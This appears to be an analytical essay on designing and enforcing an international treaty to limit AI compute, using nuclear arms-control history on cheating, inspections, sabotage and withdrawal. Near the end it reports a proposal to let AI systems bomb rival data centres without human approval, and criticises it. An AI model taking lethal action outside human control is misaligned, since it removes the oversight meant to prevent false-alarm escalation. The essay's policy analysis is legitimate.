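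In his later book, Narang counts ten states that acquired nuclear weapons. According to MIT News, six of them sprinted (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, China and India), three had shelter (Israel, Pakistan and North Korea), and only South Africa hid. In *Seeking The Bomb*, a review of the book, Switzer (2024) adds that nine other states tried hiding and failed, and that only major powers can sprint. A weak state hides when it has no better choice, and only one of the ten states that tried hiding acquired a weapon.

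South Africa, the one success, did not violate a treaty. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, after it had dismantled its bombs, so it never had to deceive inspectors who had a right to see everything. The record of hiding from a treaty is therefore worse than one in ten. Switzer warns against treating Narang's theory as more rigorous than it is. The theory starts with whether a state faces an acute threat, but such a threat is usually why the state wants a bomb.

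A sprinter is better defined as a state that others cannot stop than as one that builds in the open, since the Manhattan Project was secret too. By that definition, Moscow could have sprinted in all three of its cases. Russian leaders had complained for years that the INF Treaty barred them from building a kind of missile that China was building. Moscow could have left the treaty with six months' notice, as the United States eventually did, but it hid the 9M729 missile instead.

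Russia more likely cheated in secret to keep the United States bound by the treaty's limits than from fear of punishment, since the punishment was mild. Had Russia withdrawn openly, the United States could have built its own missiles and blamed Russia for the treaty's collapse. The Soviet biological programme fits this explanation less well, because the United States had already renounced such weapons on its own, though exposure could have led it to reverse that decision. Nobody outside the Kremlin has seen enough of its deliberations to settle the question.

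The same motive would apply to a hidden cluster. If China or the United States wanted more computing power than a treaty allowed, it could withdraw, but its rival would then be free to race. A secret cluster would provide the extra computing power without prompting the rival to race. A great power would therefore fear discovery mostly because its rival might stop holding back. It would have the most to lose under a strict treaty, because the rival would be giving up the most.

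A country also has to be able to carry out its threat to resume racing quickly. The United States had no comparable missile ready when the INF Treaty ended, so its freedom to build one did Russia little immediate harm. A country that had kept its declared chips in working order could respond to a hidden cluster much sooner.

### When states leave openly

The strongest states have faced almost no consequences for openly leaving arms control treaties. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the INF Treaty in 2019, each time with the required notice, and no government punished it. Both treaties allowed withdrawal, which matters here because an AI treaty would probably allow it too.

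North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested its first nuclear bomb in October 2006. The Security Council imposed no sanctions on it for leaving and acted only in 2006, after missile and nuclear tests. Heavy sanctions have since kept the country poor but have not made it disarm. Narang told MIT News that North Korea could not have acquired the bomb without China's protection.

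Iran may be the next state to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In October, Inkstick's *Will Iran Ditch the Non-Proliferation Treaty?* (2026) described the country as at a crossroads while the United States continued to wage war on it. In November, Iran's parliament discussed withdrawal and a possible change in nuclear doctrine, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). Ten days later, the chairman of the parliament's national security committee said members were ready to pass a withdrawal law urgently, NEWSru.co.il reported in *Парламент Ирана готов в экстренном порядке принять закон о выходе из договора* (2026).

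A state that has already suffered sanctions and two bombing campaigns has less to fear from leaving than it had in 2024. Deterrence depends on what a state would still lose by violating, and this state has already absorbed most of the available punishment. Other states could still invade, or offer to lift the existing penalties in return for compliance.

### Why punishment fell mostly on smaller states

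Foreign aircraft have bombed nuclear facilities in Iraq, Syria and Iran, but no state has bombed the Soviet Union, Russia or China for breaking an arms agreement. Size alone does not explain the difference, because North Korea also escaped attack. Its geography and allies protected it at first, and its nuclear weapons did so later.

Even smaller states often escape punishment when the countries able to act have little at stake. Roberts observed in 2001 that Middle Eastern governments showed little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian governments little interest in Iraq's. Governments also use disputed evidence as an excuse not to act. The Reagan administration failed to convince many allies that the Soviet Union and its partners were using chemical and biological weapons in Asia, and Roberts thinks the episode damaged American credibility for years. He also found few violators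 that returned to compliance without a change of regime.

The victim of a hidden AI cluster might find it easier to gather support, provided other governments believed that a runaway AI system would endanger every region. If they saw AI mainly as a source of military advantage, most would leave the dispute to the United States and China.

### Programmes missing from the record

The table includes only programmes that were started and later discovered. Adding undetected violations would make monitoring look worse, and adding governments that considered cheating but decided against it would make deterrence look better.

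Cases of states caught cheating are least informative about the effect of cost, because inspectors would never hear of a poor government that rejected a secret programme at the first meeting as too expensive. The states that did begin were the ones least sensitive to cost, so their persistence is weak evidence about the rest. Narang counts at least 29 countries that made some effort towards nuclear weapons and 19 that tried to build them. Some of the other ten may have stopped because of the cost, although Switzer reports that the main reason in Sweden and Switzerland was domestic doubt about whether a bomb would make them safer.

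Knox and Squassoni (2021) credit the Non-Proliferation Treaty with a pivotal role in halting the spread of nuclear weapons. The treaty has 191 parties, and only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. These figures are some evidence that most governments either never wanted to cheat or decided against it, but they don't show how much inspections contributed compared with alliances, cost and lack of interest.

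Probably few governments have built nuclear weapons and kept them secret, because a government that wants to deter its enemies has to let them know it has a bomb, usually by testing one. A government could use a hidden AI system for espionage or weapons research for years without revealing it. Attempts to hide AI could therefore succeed more often than attempts to hide nuclear weapons, and outsiders would have more trouble measuring how often they do.

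### Sabotage as a deterrent between nuclear powers

No nuclear power is known to have destroyed another's forbidden programme. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, nevertheless argue that the threat of such attacks can restrain the great powers in AI. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the idea that Arnold criticized. They think it already exists, because large AI projects are easy to spy on and damage, and no nuclear-armed state would let a rival gain complete dominance or lose control of a superintelligent system.

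The possible responses escalate from espionage to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centers or their power plants, and finally threats to assets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and his co-authors think physical attacks are probably unnecessary. They want governments to build data centers far from cities and to make this escalation ladder clear in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a general war.

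They doubt that a state could protect its project by burying it. Construction would take three to five times as long as for an ordinary data center, the total cost would reach several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could sabotage the project before it was finished. These figures are for protecting the world's largest supercomputer against missiles and do not cover a smaller cluster whose owner relies on secrecy.

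Hendrycks and colleagues call a voluntary halt to AI development "toothless" without verification and the threat of force. But, like Scher, they think the threat of attack could persuade a state to accept inspections.

Critics mainly object that the threat isn't credible. An attack on American or Chinese soil could lead to massive retaliation, and no single event would clearly mark the moment to strike. A government that believed it was close to superintelligence might also accept enormous risks to finish building it. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the early 1960s, when the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme, as evidence that leaders contemplate preventive action. But the outcome favours the critics, because Washington did not attack even though China had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with until its first test in 1964.

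But nuclear weapons don't rule out every attack. India bombed targets inside Pakistan in 2019, and in 2025 the two countries struck each other's air bases without using nuclear weapons. Those attacks were brief, and neither side was trying to destroy a programme that the other thought essential to its survival. Cyberattacks carry less risk of escalation, and some leave few traces. But covert sabotage can stop a particular project more readily than it can discourage the next one, because if the project's owner blames a software fault, nobody learns that cheating brings punishment.

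### How much time a strike would buy

A quantitative model of strikes on AI computing suggests that attacks would delay a determined great power but not stop it. The model takes forecasts of chip supply and algorithmic progress in the United States and China, removes part of a country's computing power, and calculates how much later that country would reach superintelligence. In the model, the delay is generally between one and five years, but never more than three if the attack comes in the last year before superintelligence.

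Destroying between half and nine-tenths of a country's existing computing power has little effect, because new chips soon replace the old ones. Destroying the chip factories produces a peak delay almost ten times as long, but only if the attack comes early, before the country has installed most of the chips it needs. Attacking both the chips and the factories stays effective for longer. To do much better, the attacker would have to keep destroying about nine-tenths of all new computing power as it came online, which amounts to a sustained war.

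The victim's government can also take control of the surviving computing power. In the model, giving nine-tenths of it to the leading developer nearly cancels the effect of the combined attack. After a strike on the factories alone, that developer could end up with more computing power than it would otherwise have had. A serious attack would involve several dozen sites, and China would have to hit more of them than the United States would, with forces less able to reach them.

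These results assume that the victim keeps building at its planned rate, with no treaty in force. They apply best to open breakout, in which a great power turns its declared chips to forbidden work and the other side has to disable dozens of known sites. Under a working treaty, a hidden cluster would be one target or a few, and chip accounting would make its chips hard to replace. Destroying it could therefore set the cheat back much further than in the model. But the attacker would have to find it first, and the coalition's two-item target list in Iraq shows how incomplete an attacker's knowledge can be.

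An attack may also change what the victim wants. After Israel destroyed Iraq's reactor in 1981, Iraq put more people and money into a secret nuclear program. A great power that lost a small hidden cluster might likewise expand its secret AI work, or leave the treaty and develop AI as fast as it could. Syria, which had one reactor, a foreign supplier and no way to replace what it lost, never rebuilt. A small state with a single smuggled cluster would be in much the same position.

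## What this means for the design of a treaty

A treaty can make a hidden cluster more expensive, easier to find, less useful, or more dangerous to be caught with. Most measures do more than one of these, and few affect great powers and smaller states equally. The table sorts eight measures by the part of a government's decision each mainly changes, and its ratings are judgements.

| Measure | Mainly changes | Effect on great powers | Effect on smaller states | Cost to honest parties |
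|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing chips to non-parties | Price | Weak | Strong | Lost sales, resentment |
| Counting existing chips at entry | Detection | Moderate | Strong | Disclosure of stocks, some disruption |
| Monitoring chip factories | Price and detection | Moderate at first, stronger later | Strong | Low, since there are few factories |
| A low compute threshold | Gain | Moderate | Strong | Many more sites to register |
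| Protecting insiders who report | Detection | Moderate, weaker in China | Varies with the regime | Low |
| Challenge inspections | Detection | Moderate, if both accept them | Strong | Loss of secrets |
| Responses agreed in advance | Punishment | Moderate | Strong | Losses for the states that respond |
| Placing computing power within a rival's reach | Punishment | Disputed | Weak | Very high |

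### Raising the price

According to MIRI, its revised definition of a cluster that states must register nearly doubles an evader's cost. For the rich state in the earlier example, with *B* and *S* at 500 and *K* at 20, doubling the premium from 3 to 6 lowers the break-even detection probability only from 0.44 to 0.38. But a state that could barely afford the original cost would have to give up hiding its computing.

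Refusing to sell chips raises the cost of hiding computing more, and it is almost the only measure that affects a state outside the treaty, since inspectors have no right to visit one. The refusal can work because so few companies make the chips. TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025).

The United States nearly tried setting different limits for different classes of state. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) describes a rule that would have let each country in a middle tier, from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia, import chips equal to up to roughly 50,000 H100s between 2025 and 2027. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply. The cap would have stopped Saudi Arabia from legally buying enough chips for a cluster of 100,000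 H100-equivalents. It would still have allowed five times the chips needed for a hidden cluster of 10,000, and slower chips such as Nvidia's H20 did not count towards it.

Export controls on AI chips do not constrain the United States, and they will constrain China less as Chinese factories improve. But they also keep chips concentrated in a few countries, which Scher and Thiergart see as a benefit because a treaty then needs the cooperation of fewer governments.

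### Counting chips at entry and at the factory

Counting chips when the treaty begins covers those that already exist, and monitoring factories covers those made later. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists inspections of data centers and chip factories, along with chips that automatically report their location. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start immediately with low-tech methods, by visiting data centers, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. Chips that report their location would first need better protection against tampering.

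The equipment looks cheap. A summary of the Kokotajlo interview in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* puts the initial hardware for Plan A in the single-digit billions of dollars. Each new data center would then cost 0.1 to 1 percent more, or $36 million to $360 million for a site like Colossus 2. But Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* points out that many of the essential systems do not exist. By the project's own assessment, core work on physical inspection and reliable reporting has either not started or fallen behind.

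The count at entry also has to deal with chips that a country's own government cannot find. Kokotajlo imagines that China and the United States both want a deal, but Beijing doesn't know where its smuggled chips are and Washington assumes they are in a secret Chinese project. The deal fails even though neither side is cheating. He says it matters more for a deal that China knows where its chips are than that the United States does. He would therefore either enforce the American export controls properly or repeal them.

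Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents have been smuggled. An amnesty might persuade some owners to declare them. Resellers would have a reason to come forward if the United States promised not to prosecute them or confiscate their chips, and China bought back any chip declared before a fixed date. Washington would have to accept that some smugglers made a profit, and China would have to let foreign inspectors see how many smuggled chips it had obtained.

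Counting a state's chips when it enters the treaty constrains a smaller state more than a great power. An error of 1 percent leaves 160,000 chips unaccounted for in a stock of 16 million, but only 1,000 in a stock of 100,000. Monitoring chip factories would narrow this difference over a period of years, because even China could then replace worn-out hidden chips only from monitored production. Better algorithms would partly offset this by letting the remaining hidden chips do more.

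### Where to set the threshold

A low compute threshold reduces what a state can do without telling anyone. It also makes a breach easier to prove, because a room of unregistered chips is enough proof. But it requires many more honest owners to register. Scher and colleagues' draft sets the threshold at 16 H100s, so universities and fairly small companies would have to register.

Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that several facilities with around 5,000 chips each might together carry out a large training run, so monitoring may have to extend to relatively small data centers. One compromise is to set a low size threshold for registration and regularly inspect only larger sites. A register costs little, and its main use is to make any large undeclared cluster a clear violation of the treaty.

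A fixed threshold also goes out of date as algorithms improve. A treaty could lower the threshold on a schedule or require a new decision for each change. Requiring a new decision is more accurate but lets any state with a veto block the change.

Smaller states would feel a low limit most, since a few hundred chips might be their whole project.

Negotiators would have to set the size of cluster that owners must register separately from the size that inspectors must be able to find, because nobody could search all of China for 16 chips. They would also have to decide how quickly inspectors must find a hidden cluster and with what probability. As the experience with nuclear tests shows, these detection requirements may be harder to agree on than the limit itself.

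### Insiders and inspectors

Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective, partly because they can check almost any kind of claim. MIRI's treaty would offer rewards and legal protection to researchers who report a secret project.

Protection can help even if each person remains unlikely to talk. In the earlier example, each person who knew about a cluster had a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing it, so a project with 500 staff had a 39 percent chance of exposure. If protection raised each person's chance to two in a thousand, the project's chance of exposure would rise to 63 percent. Honest parties would lose little beyond some commercial secrets and the time spent investigating some false reports.

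A law that forbids retaliation against whistleblowers would help an engineer in Texas but do little for one in North Korea. For people in closed states, a treaty would have to offer asylum, money and a way out for their families. The Soviet scientist who exposed the biological weapons programme did so after he had reached Britain. The Chinese government would see such offers as an invitation to defect, so they might be hard to include in a treaty that China would sign.

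Challenge inspections let one party demand to see a place that another has not declared. Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China could order random inspections or visit a site that a party suspected. The Chemical Weapons Convention has contained a similar right since 1997, but no member used it in the first 25 years. A government that demands an inspection risks revealing its intelligence sources, and it is embarrassed if the site turns out to be an ordinary warehouse. A yearly quota of inspections that needed no justification would reduce both problems, but the parties would have to agree on its size.

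### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963, Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and Washington wanted seven. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors had to check on site. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, not the results of a technical calculation. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty, and that summer they settled for a ban that excluded underground tests.

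Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, uses the episode to introduce a theory by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman about why arms control is rare. A state needs enough access to tell whether its rival is complying, but that access can also show it where to strike the rival in a later war. An agreement is possible only if some level of access would reassure the inspecting state without endangering the inspected one. The problem is worst when a state can't check compliance from outside and when forbidden and permitted work go on in the same buildings.

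A treaty needs enough inspections to raise the chance of discovery above a state's break-even detection probability, the point at which cheating stops being worthwhile. Suppose that probability is 0.44 and each inspection has a 15 percent chance of exposing a hidden cluster. Three inspections a year would find the cluster 39 percent of the time, so the state would cheat. Four would deter it by raising the chance to 48 percent, and seven would raise it to 68 percent. Now suppose each inspection harms an honest state by 20 units through lost secrets, and the agreement is worth 100 units to it. That state would accept at most five inspections a year. The two sides could therefore settle on four or five, but an opening offer of three and a demand for seven both fall outside that range.

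These figures are all invented, but they illustrate what better technology might do. If improved analysis raised the chance of discovery per inspection to 20 percent, three inspections would be enough to deter cheating. But if it also doubled what inspectors learned about everything else, the honest state would lose 40 per inspection and accept only two, so no agreement would be possible even though each inspection was more effective.

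Daley thinks this could happen with AI. An analyst with good AI tools could combine innocuous compliance reports with satellite images, hiring and electricity use to infer when a laboratory runs its experiments or how fast a country could mobilise its computing power. The inspected state also has to worry about what later systems will learn from the data it shares today. It therefore offers less, which leaves its rival less certain and more inclined to ask for intrusive access. Daley concludes that a technically stronger monitor can make agreement harder to reach.

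Domestic politics can narrow it further. Daley cites Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification to argue that no instrument can settle how much checking is enough. During the debate on test bans, experts knew that an explosion in a large enough cavity would send out a weaker signal. Opponents of a ban made the assumptions most favourable to a cheat, while supporters stressed the difficulty of such a test and the consequences of being caught. Daley expects a similar dispute over a compute threshold, in which some objections will reveal real defects and others will be attempts to kill the treaty, presented as engineering requirements.

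Daley's conclusion follows only if the secrets lost grow faster than the chance of detection as monitoring increases, and that varies a good deal between measures. His example is a declared training run on chips that may also serve intelligence agencies or military programmes, where an inspector can hardly avoid learning something valuable. An inspector would learn much less about how chips are used from counting them as they leave a factory, or from finding an undeclared building empty.

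Great powers probably find the trade-off harder, because they have more military secrets in their data centers and a rival that can exploit them. A weak state may have fewer secrets but more to fear from losing one. A government that expects air strikes will remember that American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used UN inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications.

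Daley's main remedy is "filterability." He means that monitoring equipment should separate the answer about compliance from everything else it could record, and that the inspected state should be able to check what information leaves the building. He mentions recent work that measured and reduced leaks of other information in six limited verification tasks, but says nobody has shown that the methods would hold up against a determined government. He also proposes that technical teams from different countries test possible methods together before their governments take positions. A group of scientists did this for the monitoring of nuclear tests, though it took two decades.

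Preparation could start now, even if Washington and Beijing have not decided that they want limits. Harack and colleagues argue that near-term research can reduce the cost of verification and the security worries it causes. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures.

### Finding a cluster in time

According to Daley, a treaty provides information but no warning if it detects a forbidden training run only after someone has trained and copied the model. A trained model is a file, and no inspector could prove that every copy was gone. Other states can force a weak government to shut down its cluster, but that won't recover the file.

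The time available to detect a breach depends on the kind of breach. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents running at a third of its rated speed would complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about five weeks. Scher and colleagues' draft has states update their registers every 90 days, so a run on declared chips could start and finish between updates. Kokotajlo raises a similar problem with monthly audits, since a company could do as it liked between visits. Plan A would instead have every research data center publish its activity continuously, so that rival companies and foreign governments could read it.

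A hidden cluster takes years to build. If inspectors find it before it is running, the state has lost the money it spent and gained nothing. A treaty should therefore direct most inspections at chip shipments and the early stages of construction. It also needs a fast procedure for challenge inspections, because a suspected state that can argue over access for a year may finish the cluster and get what it wanted from it before inspectors arrive.

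The leading country may not want both sides to have warning. Daley thinks two rivals would both value mutual warning if neither expected a small lead to last. But if a large enough lead brought a permanent advantage, the leader would gain nothing from letting its rival see how far ahead it was. An American government that believed this would reject even the cheapest monitoring.

### Responses agreed in advance

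Daley wants the parties to agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and what the consequences will be. His examples of a first response are more intensive inspections and suspending access to each other's markets. These are mild, but they fit the evidence that the certainty of punishment deters better than its severity. They also fit the record of the last sixty years, in which great powers that broke arms agreements mostly faced complaints.

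If a great power cheats, the response has to be one that the other side can carry out alone and would want to carry out. A vote is useless if the accused has a veto, and threats to bomb are hard to believe. One possibility is a right of compensation. If inspectors find 50,000 undeclared chips in one country, the other may add 50,000 to its own permitted total. Iklé's objection applies here, because a country that loses only the advantage it gained by cheating has little reason not to try. Doubling the compensation to 100,000 chips would leave the cheat worse off, but it would also add to the total computing power that the treaty exists to limit. Doubling therefore makes more sense under a rising cap than during a halt.

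Smaller states depend on others for chips, so the parties can punish them by stopping deliveries. This threat is credible because the suppliers would lose little by carrying it out. It is weak against a state such as North Korea, which already receives no deliveries, unless the treaty first gives that state a benefit it would badly want to keep.

Governments that agree on responses in advance also give up the freedom to overlook a breach for diplomatic reasons, as London and Washington did with Gorbachev. They might then refuse to find that a breach had occurred. A graduated scale of responses makes that less likely, because the first step is small enough to take on moderate evidence.

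### Computing power within the other side's reach

Plan A makes the most ambitious attempt to render punishment of a great power credible. Under its scheme, called Mutually Assured Compute Destruction, the United States would build its new data centers in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada. Each country could then seize the other's data centers without firing at its homeland. The chips would also stop working unless they regularly received a coded message from the rival country. Kokotajlo expects that owners about to lose a site would wreck their chips to stop the rival from taking them.

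The scheme exists because Plan A lets computing power grow about a hundredfold by 2033. If the deal then collapsed, the race to superintelligence would be much faster than if nobody had signed it. Tom Davidson calls the added chips "dry tinder". Using the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times the computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast, he calculates that it would run 25 times faster in 2033 and about 600 times faster in 2040. Speaking to Lawfare in August, Kokotajlo guessed that the factor was three instead of five, which would make the explosion about ten times faster in 2033 and about 80 times faster in 2040. Even at this lower rate, a year of progress in 2033 would take about five weeks. One reader of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objected that some research steps take a fixed time however many chips are available.

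Davidson has three objections to the scheme. A rival might need days to detect a violation, and by then the cheat could have copied its new model somewhere safe. Destroying the data centers might also take days, especially if the cheat had troops ready to defend them. He worries most that the injured state might decide not to act. It would lose its own data centers in return, so the fear of retaliation that deters nuclear attacks would here deter it from punishing the cheat.

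Davidson points out that a country that cheated could soon replace its chips if its factories and robots survived, so the scheme has to cover those as well. By the 2030s, they would make up most of the physical economy. He notes that Nvidia successfully lobbied Washington to remove export controls on its chips. The pressure against destroying most of the physical economy would be far greater.

The threat would also be less believable coming from China than from the United States. By Davidson's figures, if only the cold-storage reserves were left, China would go from having more than half as much computing power as the United States to having a tenth as much. Carrying out the threat would therefore widen the American lead, whichever country had cheated.

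In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo says that destroying data centers is meant to cost a huge amount, because governments would otherwise threaten it over tariffs. He wants them to reserve it for something that frightens a major power more than losing its data centers does, and to use ordinary diplomacy for everything else. He concedes that a future president might announce that American companies had found a safe path to superintelligence, and that other governments might be too unsure of the danger to destroy anything. Kokotajlo thinks the world would still be better off than without the deal, because it would have had several more years to prepare. He told Lawfare that Plan A could work without the destruction scheme, at greater risk, and called the scheme a fail-safe.

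That reply is more convincing for the collapse of an agreement than for deterrence. By Kokotajlo's own test, a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips would not justify wrecking two economies, and both governments would know it. The scheme might deter a great power from breaking out openly, but the treaty would still need a smaller response to a hidden cluster that somebody would be willing to use.

Friedman argues that placing data centers where a rival can reach them gives each side a reason to attack first in a crisis or after a false alarm, because the data centers are valuable and easy to destroy. Nuclear forces, by contrast, can be stable because enough weapons survive an attack to strike back. The critic in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that the two governments would be trading a diffuse and uncertain risk from AI for a concrete one.

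Davidson suggests that the problem of will might be solved by letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centers without human approval if they detect a violation. This would make the threat believable, but it would also make Friedman's false alarm much worse. Bessent says Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen in November 2026 that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and Davidson's idea would conflict with that principle.

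A third power would make the scheme more awkward. Davidson notes that if Europe reached the frontier, some of its data centers would presumably lie within American reach and others within Chinese reach. The United States could then no longer destroy all of them alone and would have to rely on China to destroy the rest. The arrangement is unnecessary for a small state with a few thousand chips, because stronger states can already reach whatever it has.

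Davidson would rather avoid the problem by stopping the growth of hardware first. Governments could then allow more data centers later if the centers turn out to be safe, whereas changing course from Plan A would mean demolishing valuable ones. The day after Plan A appeared, its lead author, Thomas Larsen, acknowledged in the AI Futures Project's list of further work that a version limiting computing power would address the objection and be easier to enforce. Kokotajlo calls limiting hardware a very reasonable alternative, but replies that a data center can be switched off, while nobody can uninvent an algorithm.

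### One set of rules or two

Treaties that openly rank their members tend to cause resentment. The Washington Naval Treaty allowed Japan three-fifths of the battleship tonnage it allowed Britain or the United States, and Japan gave notice of withdrawal in 1934. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to all other members. Inspectors have a right to check those other members, while the five choose which of their sites to offer for inspection. That arrangement has lasted more than half a century, partly because the members without weapons received help with civilian nuclear power in return.

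An AI treaty could avoid some of this by applying the same threshold, register and ban on hidden clusters to everyone, and varying only the checks and the responses to violations. The United States and China would accept permanent monitoring of their factories and a quota of inspections on each other's territory, since the expense of hiding computing won't deter them. A state with a few thousand chips would need a count of its chips when it joined, supervised deliveries and an occasional visit. The response to a violation would be the one most likely to hurt the violator, so a smaller state would lose its supply of chips, while a great power would see its rival released from the limits.

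This would be easier to defend than a tiered system, because the strongest members would face the heaviest inspections. It would still be unequal, because MIRI's draft gives two countries a veto, and an inspection quota is of little use to a state that can't staff inspections or act on what they find. Smaller states might reasonably ask for a share of the inspector posts, and for chips or access to AI systems in exchange for giving up their own.

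Some smaller states have bargaining power. Daley notes that a real agreement would depend on other states that host chips and cloud services. Friedman lists Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the European Union among those that would bargain over exemptions, technology and security guarantees, and he doubts the claim that worldwide participation would be surprisingly easy to get. He would begin with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either side could reverse. Scher and colleagues also reach their full agreement in stages. But the two measures that work best on smaller states are refusing chips to outsiders and monitoring the factories, and Washington and Beijing can't carry out either without help. They would need Taiwan and the Netherlands from the first stage, and both could demand major concessions in return.
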